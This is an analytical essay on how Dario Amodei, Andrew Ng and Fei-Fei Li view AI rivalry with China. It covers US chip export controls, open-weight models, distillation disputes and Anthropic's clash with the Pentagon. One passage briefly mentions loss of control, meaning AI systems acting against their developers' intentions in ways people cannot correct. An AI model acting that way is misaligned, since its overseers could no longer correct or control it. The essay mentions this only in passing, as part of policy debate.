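# A democratic lead or open global science: how Amodei, Ng and Li see AI rivalry with China

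## The people and the dispute over chips and models

Dario Amodei and Andrew Ng, two of the best-known figures in American artificial intelligence (AI), worked together in 2014 and 2015 at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, the Chinese company that runs China's largest search engine. Both helped to build a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin. Amodei now heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and argues that the United States and other democracies must stay well ahead of China. Ng, one of the field's most widely followed teachers, wants developers everywhere to be able to download AI models and build on them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spent her childhood in China, defends open science, public research and the freedom of scientists to move between countries.

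The policies at issue are mostly American. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips companies use to train AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a strong model that anyone could download. American officials and companies have argued ever since about whether models need protection too.

### Three careers

In 2011 Ng helped start Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data. He left Google in 2012 to co-found Coursera, an online course company. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at Baidu, where he directed research teams in China and California. He is the only one of the three to have held a senior post at a Chinese company. He has since founded DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose newsletter carries many of his comments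 on China.

Amodei joined the Silicon Valley laboratory in late 2014 and stayed about a year. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes the system the group built, a single neural network that turned recorded speech into text, replacing the chain of separate components that most speech recognisers used at the time. The paper lists its 34 authors, including Ng, in alphabetical order, so Amodei's position as first author does not indicate how much he contributed. The team trained the system on 11,940 hours of English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin, and its error rate in English was up to 43% lower than that of the team's previous system. It matched or beat paid human transcribers on several benchmarks. The researchers attributed these results to the design of the network, the amount of data and the scale of the computation, and Amodei has since traced his belief in scale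 to this period.

He went from Baidu to Google Brain and then to OpenAI, where as vice-president of research he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of colleagues. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview from early 2025, he said the group had found that AI systems improve broadly with more computation and data, and had concluded that such systems would matter for national security. They left, he said, because they did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking the consequences seriously.

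Li was a young teenager when her family immigrated from China to New Jersey with less than $20, according to *Fei-Fei Li* (2023), an interview published by her own institute, Stanford HAI. She worked in restaurants and in her parents' dry-cleaning shop, won a full scholarship to Princeton, and later built ImageNet, a database of 15 million images in 22,000 categories that gave researchers a common test for image recognition. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won ImageNet's annual contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two graphics chips, which led much of the field to turn to deep learning. In 2017, while on leave from Stanford as chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, Li announced a Google AI research centre in Beijing, seven years after Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China.

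### What a frontier model is, and what it takes to build one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that until shortly before the interview, only three to five companies could build such models, all of them American. He said DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering.

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights". To train it, a computer feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts each number slightly to improve its predictions. The computer repeats this over trillions of words. Nearly all of the work is multiplication, and most of the multiplications can run at the same time. That suits the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip engineers first developed to draw images in video games.

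"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run models, which in practice depends on the number and quality of chips. The Baidu system already needed a lot of it. One training run would have taken a single GPU three to six weeks, so Amodei and colleagues spread each run over 8 or 16 GPUs and finished in three to five days. The largest clusters now hold hundreds of thousands of chips. These chips must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of the chips.

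Training costs have risen as models have grown. Amodei recalled that he and his colleagues first measured the effect of scale on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that it would hold at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. In 2025 he estimated that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on models was rising about tenfold. If he is right, cheaper training does not make chips less important, because a developer with more of them can still train a better model. Chips are also a constraint after training, during what engineers call inference, because every answer a model gives a user takes computation.

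Very few companies can supply the hardware. Nvidia, in California, designs the leading GPUs, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of them. TSMC depends on machines from a handful of toolmakers, above all ASML in the Netherlands, whose scanners print the circuit patterns onto silicon. China's main challenger to Nvidia is Huawei. In The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, from December 2026, the investor Stephen Wu explained that Chinese developers make up for weaker domestic chips by using more of them, which takes more power and costs more money. Because so much of the supply chain is American or in friendly countries, the US government can restrict it in a way it cannot restrict ideas.

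The finished model, by contrast, is a computer file. Most American frontier developers keep that file to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can refuse a request or close an account. Some developers, including DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, instead release models with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. Full open source also includes the training data and the code. Once the weights are published, nobody can recall the copies.

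A rival can also learn from a closed model without obtaining the file. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies do this with their own systems to get smaller, cheaper versions, and nobody objects. The dispute is over distillation without permission. A syndicated report that NDTV carried in September 2026 described American accusations of "industrial-scale" theft by this method. Anthropic had just made a somewhat different accusation, that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. China's government has called the recent US claims groundless.

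### US chip controls, October 2022 to December 2026

The export controls in this dispute are US and allied rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the American rules. It issued the first broad set in October 2022, the biggest change in US policy on technology exports to China in decades, according to Reuters' November 2026 explainer *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to*. BIS said the rules were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage".

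The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 with slower links, which it could legally sell in China. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover the H800 and similar designs. It also began to require licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). After the 2023 changes, Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower processor with ample fast memory. The H20 is useful for inference but poorly suited to training frontier models.

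Joe Biden's administration extended the controls twice more in its last weeks. On 2 December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI processors, and further chipmaking equipment and software (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor*, 2024). In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the first time controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted open weights. In May 2025, days before it was due to take effect, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

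In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, but in July it let them resume after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president in person. Huang agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the sales on television by saying they would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20. From then on, chip sales depended on both governments, and Beijing, which wanted its companies to use domestic processors, was sometimes stricter than Washington.

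The H200 ran into the same difficulty. It is a far stronger chip, one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by having officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. A 25% tariff also applied.

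By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to records released by a House committee and cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Deliveries began later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, while about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s but gave no reason.

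The announcement came during a scandal. Huang had resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over the diversion of chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days later, after Trump pressed its directors. Lau and colleagues describe how members of both parties in Congress called for tighter controls.

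The controls had left an obvious gap by governing who received a chip but not who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and log in to them. In mid-November BIS (2026) issued a rule against such "remote computing arrangements". It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, and adds licence requirements for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates. Trump still called selling chips below the most advanced tier "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves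 to curb remote access*.

Congress may go further. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed had agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, though Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the ban as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require a means of tracking advanced chips abroad, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools after a period of negotiation with allies. For now, regulations keep Blackwell chips and their successors off limits to China. The H200 can still be sold to China under licence, but Nvidia no longer ships it there.

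### The disagreement

Amodei, Ng and Li differ over how freely chips, models, research papers and people should move between the United States and China. Amodei wants tighter controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of September 2026, he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies hold a lead "as large as possible", as NDTV reported. Ng focuses on open models, which he wants American developers to keep publishing even though Chinese developers can use them too. Li has said less about chips than about universities. She wants them to remain able to do frontier research, publish it and recruit talent from abroad. Ng's and Amodei's positions partly overlap. Ng also wants the United States to stay ahead, and has warned that China could overtake it, partly because of Chinese open models. Amodei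 also wants talks with China, and in his 2026 essay he appealed for a slowdown.

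## Amodei's case for a lead held by democracies

Amodei argues that AI with the abilities of a country of brilliant people will arrive soon, that it will become the main source of military and economic power, and that it will let repressive governments do without human enforcers. He concludes that it matters a great deal which governments have it first. He has made this case since 2024 in long essays on his website, in interviews and through Anthropic's policy papers. Over that time, his proposals have changed more than his premises.

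### A "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described what he calls powerful AI, a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could do whatever a person can do at a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

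Amodei gives two reasons for expecting it soon. He says that more computation has brought steady gains for a decade, and that AI has begun to speed up its own development. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that AI already produced much of Anthropic's code, and that within one or two years a generation of models might build the next one on its own. He acknowledged that progress could be much slower than he imagines.

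He has already moved his predicted dates slightly later. In January 2025 he thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A year later he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but could also be considerably further off. In May 2026 Anthropic said it expected such systems to arrive by 2028.

The policy depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. In an interview published in early 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI instead arrives in the late 2030s, denying China chips now would slow the country down in years that matter little, and Chinese chipmakers might catch up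 before the critical period.

On military and economic power, Amodei relies mostly on thought experiments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, whose owner could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He suggested that a nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. He does not derive these numbers, and the population was 10 million in the ChinaTalk interview and 50 million in the January 2026 essay. Three years is also a longer lead than he thinks the United States can achieve, since he told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years was not feasible.

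Amodei also gave a reason for caution in his 2024 essay, where he argued that intelligence has diminishing returns because other things eventually limit what it can accomplish. In a footnote, he therefore expected AI that builds better AI to have a smaller effect than readers might imagine. By January 2026 he was worried about a "runaway advantage", in which the leading country uses each generation of AI to design the next and its rivals cannot catch up. He has not explained how much of his earlier caution he still holds.

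The best concrete evidence for this premise comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human direction. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, gives the example of Firefox, whose developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the model's help than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. This is the company's account of its own product, but it does show how a single model could shift the balance between states in computer security, where new capabilities don't have to be manufactured in factories as drones and missiles do.

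Amodei argues that autocracies today are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out their orders, and people are often unwilling to go beyond a certain point. He expects AI to remove that limit. He describes swarms of millions or more armed drones that could defeat a foreign army or follow every citizen at home, and surveillance systems that could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so outright. A personal AI agent that had learned about someone over many years could reshape that person's opinions. An AI adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck," could advise a ruler on how to use all of these together.

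China already has some of this. Anthropic pointed to Xinjiang, where security agencies use facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. This is strong evidence that the Chinese state will use AI for repression when it can, but weaker evidence that AI can replace the police and officials who still operate the system.

In January 2026, Amodei ranked the actors he fears and put the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries came second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

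Amodei considers two reasons to worry less. The first is nuclear deterrence, since a country facing conquest by drones could threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He is not confident this would work, because powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches. A government might also take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment to retaliate. The second reason is that defences might improve alongside attacks. He argues that only comparably powerful AI could supply such defences, so a country's safety would still depend on who has that AI.

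Amodei worries that even in a stable balance, where several powers have powerful AI and none can defeat the others, each might use it to repress its own population permanently, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This complicates the argument for a lead, because an American lead might protect Taiwan and the United States but would not by itself help people in Xinjiang. To help them, a strategy has to change how autocracies behave at home.

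### The entente strategy

In 2024 Amodei proposed an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies seeks a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, build larger systems quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Amodei called the strategy his "current guess" and said that a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute, described roughly the same plan.

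The coalition then uses its advantage in AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot is a share in AI's benefits, which it offers to a growing group of countries if they support its efforts to promote democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off if they also stop competing with the democracies, because they then receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped this could produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracies had the upper hand.

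Amodei also thought democracies might provide people in autocracies with information and AI services that their governments could not block. He imagined dissidents carrying an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. He hoped that better health and more prosperity would gradually increase support for democracy as well. He presented all of this as a hope, and wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was perhaps not even likely.

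Under these terms, the CCP would have to give up military competition and tolerate services meant to loosen its hold on power. Amodei wrote that isolation and military inferiority would push adversaries to accept. But China has nuclear weapons, and the entente strategy works against it only if its leaders would rather accept such a bargain than run serious risks to avoid it. In 2024 Amodei called for "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance carrot and stick, but did not describe them.

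### Unipolar and bipolar worlds

Three months later DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, and some commentators concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important. Most of the essay is about what DeepSeek's models cost to train, but it ends with his clearest statement of what he thinks is at stake.

Amodei expected powerful AI to require millions of chips. Several American companies would certainly have that many in 2026 or 2027, so the outcome depended on whether Chinese companies would too. If they did, both countries would have powerful AI, which he called a "bipolar world". Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a time, in a "unipolar world". He thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

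Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. Even if American and Chinese AI systems were equally good, he argued, China could probably direct more of its talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a larger industrial base. Together, these advantages might give it a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

The industrial point is more convincing. If AI designs better drones, the country with more factories can build more of them. The point about talent and money assumes that the United States would leave much of its AI in civilian use while an equally capable rival armed itself. Yet Amodei also believes AI will be the dominant source of military power, which would give the United States the same reason to shift talent and money to its military. He spent only two sentences on the question in January 2025, although his case against accepting parity depends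 on the answer.

In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That lead is too small for the unipolar world Amodei wanted, but it is also not the parity of his other scenario.

In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that he wanted only to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it AI's benefits in science, medicine or quality of life. He told ChinaTalk that an American company could keep its model on its own computers and rent Chinese users time on it for developing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently. The company could refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines.

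Such an arrangement would let Chinese patients benefit from American AI, but American companies and the government that regulates them could cut China off whenever they chose. The two kinds of request are also hard to tell apart in fields such as materials science or software, where much civilian work has military uses. Amodei called powerful AI a general "dual-use technology" in the same answer.

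Amodei also wants a lead because it would buy time for safety. He said that if the United States and China were level, neither would dare to slow down, and opponents of American regulation would be right that China would jump ahead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months of that making sure its own systems were safe and still stay in front. Export controls help because they widen the gap without requiring American companies to go faster. He repeated the idea in January 2026, writing that democracies could "spend" their lead on building AI more carefully. This may be the more important use of a lead for Amodei, who also fears loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot correct. But a lead improves safety only if companies and governments slow down once they have one, and in September 2026 he had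 to appeal to them to do so.

### Two scenarios and six principles

Amodei's language became harsher in 2026. He said that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He suggested that some uses of AI for mass surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. In a stronger version of his position, he raised the possibility that autocracy could become as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution.

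Anthropic's May 2026 paper contrasts two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from copying American models through distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Washington has the leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade.

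In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones because of smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad, distillation and looser American controls. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, so having slightly weaker models does it little harm. Its hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres and models across poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

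This scenario assumes a broader competition than Amodei's 2025 argument about chip numbers. Anthropic named four fronts: model quality, domestic adoption, distribution abroad, and each society's ability to stay stable through the economic changes. It ranked model quality first but conceded that a country with worse models could still win overall by using AI more widely. If so, a lead of one or two years at the frontier may matter less than the argument about a unipolar world implied. The company also warned that the word "race" could mislead, because it did not expect a finish line at which one side would win for good.

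The two scenarios are useful for showing what Anthropic wants and fears, but they give no probabilities. They also leave out several possible futures, such as China building enough good chips of its own or an American government misusing its lead. The main choice they leave open is whether Washington adopts the company's recommendations to close loopholes in the chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI.

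Amodei's essay of June 2026 returned to the coalition and gave it more content. He proposed six principles for it:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries.
- They coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards.
- They spread AI's economic and medical benefits among themselves and help to bring them to developing countries.
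- They defend one another with AI, and produce enough drones, cyberdefences and secure computing power to do it.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it at home.
- They cooperate on economic policy, because mass unemployment in one country could spread to others.

Amodei's 2024 plan for an entente offered benefits in return for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. By June 2026 he wanted the coalition to begin with democracies and then admit less obvious partners that were prepared to meet its standards, with every member keeping full authority over its own affairs. He wrote that the most powerful nations should be democracies, "or at least" that strong protections against AI-driven repression should exist. An undemocratic government could conceivably meet that weaker condition, which makes the coalition easier to join than the entente. He still expected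 some regimes to stay outside, and wanted the coalition to be strong enough to contain them.

### Limits on democracies and the dispute with the Pentagon

Because Amodei ranks democracies second among the dangers, he wants limits on them too. His general rule, from January 2026, is that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He warned that existing law might not be enough, because the US Constitution probably allows the government to record every conversation held in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so much speech, but AI could turn it into a record of most citizens' loyalties.

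Amodei finds fully autonomous weapons and AI strategists harder to judge, since democracies may need both for their defense. He worries most about too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could command an army of drones without the thousands of cooperating soldiers that a general needs for a coup.

Within weeks these limits led to a confrontation with the US government. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the American military, and the Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February 2026 Amodei said publicly that the company could not in good conscience drop these exceptions. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to control them.

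The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

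Anthropic accepted serious commercial and political harm to keep the two limits, which is good evidence that Amodei means what he writes about democracies. The dispute also showed that his rule leaves open who decides when a use of AI would make a democracy too much like its adversaries. The Pentagon held that an elected government decides, within the law, and that a supplier has no veto. Anthropic came close to the same principle in its May paper, writing that responsibility for shaping AI's rules should rest with democratically elected governments. If that is right, a company's contract should set the limits only temporarily, if at all.

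In June Amodei proposed putting them into law. He wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic use, and to require those used abroad to answer to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders. A judge or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority and obey it. He also wanted to stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk, which current law permits. He added that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

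The United States had not adopted these safeguards when Amodei proposed them, and his fifth principle would require every coalition member to have similar ones. On a strict reading, the United States, which he expects to lead the coalition, would not yet qualify to join.

### Objections to the strategy

Some critics find the division between democracies and autocracies too simple. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a response to the June essay, describes a worldview in which like-minded democracies wall themselves off from autocracies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, a response to the DeepSeek essay, points out that American companies build AI for military use too, and objects that Amodei offers only a choice between domination by a US-owned AI and domination by a Chinese one.

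Amodei has answered that his concern is with a form of government. He told ChinaTalk that if China had liberalised over the previous 10 or 15 years, his view "would be completely different", and that he would welcome Chinese researchers at Anthropic. He has also written that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's use of AI. These answers address the suspicion that he is hostile to China as a nation, but they are weaker against the charge that his position is too simple, because governments change. He acknowledges that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, but it is hard to design export controls and military alliances that treat a declining democracy differently from a healthy one. A coalition that had armed a member with powerful AI could not easily disarm it if an election then brought an authoritarian government to power.

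The 404 Media complaint also bears on who would hold the lead. Amodei writes of democracies, but in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 a few companies, all American, have the most capable models. Allies would receive chips, shared standards and help with defence, but none of the six principles gives them a share in controlling the frontier models. In practice, the US government and a few firms in its jurisdiction would hold the lead.

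Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in June that he did not think AI could "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he said both need checks. He wants independent testers to examine frontier models and the government to be able to block unsafe ones. He recommends that companies adopt structures such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He also suggested that companies publicly promise never to build up private stocks of military hardware or use their products as propaganda. These checks would operate mainly inside the United States, so a French or Indian government worried about depending on American AI would gain little from them beyond the hope that American institutions will continue to work.

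The objection with the most serious consequences is that the strategy creates the danger it is meant to prevent. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which steps one state takes to defend itself look aggressive to another, which arms in response, leaving both less safe. The essay argues that by treating China as an enemy, Amodei makes a dangerous race more likely. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, goes further and calls the strategy contrary to American security interests. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), an opinion column that attributes Amodei's stance to Anthropic's business interests, argues more specifically that cutting Chinese companies off from Western suppliers pushed them to build their own supply chain.

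On the supply chain, Anthropic replied in May that Beijing had spent heavily on its chip industry for years before the controls began. Amodei thinks the wider race exists whatever he says about it. He described relations between the two countries to ChinaTalk as "Hobbesian international anarchy", in which no authority can enforce a promise to slow down and both governments will build AI as fast as they can. He thinks a race between equals is the most dangerous kind, because either side would risk falling behind by being careful.

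He also said that crushing China was not the plan and would probably not work. He expected a lead of two years at most, so he thought the world would eventually need some form of international governance of AI. He wanted the United States to negotiate it from a position of strength. In the meantime he supported talks on safety, though he expected modest results. He said treaties might make things 10% safer and "we should absolutely seize that 10%". He thought only compelling evidence that AI threatened every country would change both governments' calculations.

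This reasonably answers anyone who thinks the rivalry would disappear if Americans spoke more kindly of China, but it does not settle whether denying China chips makes the rivalry worse. Amodei has said publicly that a temporary lead might become permanent, and that whoever holds it could use it to contain the CCP and weaken its control at home. Chinese leaders who believe him have a strong reason to speed up their own programme, or to act before the lead becomes permanent. His two-year buffer for safety would then fall in the period when they had the most to lose by waiting.

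## Ng's case for open models

Ng thinks the United States is more likely to lose influence by holding back its AI models than by letting Chinese developers use them. He has argued this since 2023, mostly in the letters that open each issue of The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter. In 2023 he wrote mainly about what the world would lose if governments restricted open models. From 2025 he wrote more about what the United States would lose, because by then Chinese companies were releasing many of the best open models.

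### The 2023 argument against restrictions

In November 2023 Ng spoke at two meetings of government and business leaders in San Francisco, held by the World Economic Forum and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group. His message, which he summarised in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), was that governments should not outlaw open-source software or pass rules that stifle its development. He also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, along with Yann LeCun of Meta and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

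Ng wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. A foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks, is technology, while a medical device or chat service that uses the model is an application. He approved of the parts of the European Union's draft AI Act that covered software for sorting job applications or predicting crime, but objected to its reporting requirements for companies that develop foundation models, including those that planned to release their code.

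American rules on applications cannot bind a foreign army that downloads an American model. Ng knew of this objection. He described a faction in Washington that wanted to slow the release of open source to keep it from the country's adversaries, and wrote that he too would hate to see it used in unjust wars. But he thought slowing releases would sacrifice too much, because he saw AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, whose good uses far outweigh the bad. He did not try to estimate the benefits or the harms. His argument works if the harms are of a familiar kind, and he considered European worries about human extinction unnecessary. It is less persuasive to someone who expects a few misuses to be catastrophic.

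In 2023 Ng also argued for openness on the grounds that most countries would suffer if the United States, with its concentration of AI talent, slowed the spread of software, because they would find it harder to catch up. But openness also helps China catch up, and within two years Ng was warning that China might overtake the United States.

### How open models spread knowledge and influence

DeepSeek's R1 gave Ng a strong example of an open model. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week* (2025), he wrote that China had been closing the gap with the United States for two years, and that he was thrilled to see R1 released with open weights and a detailed technical report. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens (short pieces of text) for its comparable model o1, about 27 times the $2.19 charged for R1. Ng expected cheap models to make business harder for the companies that train them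 but to benefit everyone who builds products on them, such as customer-service chatbots or legal assistants.

That July, in *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), Ng argued that openness also helps a country's own AI industry improve faster. American developers keep their methods secret, which he called a reasonable business strategy. A company that wants to learn a rival's methods then has to hire the people who developed them, so spreading knowledge is slow and expensive. Chinese developers publish many of their models, undercut one another's prices and poach each other's staff and customers. Ng expected many of them to fail and the survivors to be strong. The best closed models were still American, but the best open ones were Chinese, and many Chinese open models ranked ahead of the leading ones from Google and Meta. He thought China's open models and its progress in chipmaking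 gave it a path to overtaking the United States.

Ng argues that open models carry influence because companies will build on whichever ones are available. In the DeepSeek letter, he warned that if the United States kept obstructing open source, China would dominate this part of the supply chain, and many businesses would end up with models that reflect Chinese values more than American ones. At a Los Angeles event that Gardels described in July 2026 in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Ng said that a model's answer to what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 depends on whose model it is. Ng called the Chinese companies' open releases a "brilliant move" and said that their models had spread far more widely in Africa than American ones. He added that if software companies increasingly build on Chinese models, the United States will have less say in how the technology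 develops.

His claim about values is weaker than the one about costs. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open model, and Ng recommends such models to worried governments because nobody else can control how those governments use them. Gardels likewise attributes the success of Chinese models partly to how well people can adapt them to local circumstances. But many users probably never change the defaults, and a company that has built its product around one family of models has a reason to wait for the same supplier's next version. Some influence of the kind Ng describes is therefore plausible, but it is weaker than that of a supplier that can cut off service.

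It is also unclear how much American restrictions contribute to China's lead in open models. Ng himself says the leading American developers are secretive for commercial reasons. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that explicitly supported open source, which Ng welcomed but thought insufficient to preserve the American lead. Chinese developers face commercial pressure too. An article in The Batch in June 2026 described how Alibaba had stopped publishing the weights of its strongest Qwen models and started charging for its coding tool. If Washington avoids restrictions, American companies remain free to publish their models, but they still need a business reason to do so.

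Ng's case is partly competitive. He wants the United States and other democracies to do well by being open, and in the July 2025 letter he hoped they would invest in open science so that AI would be more likely to support democracy. He does not propose a treaty or joint governance with China in any of the letters discussed here. Amodei does more to include Beijing. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he wrote that safety testing of capable models would have to be global to be effective, which means the CCP would have to agree to it.

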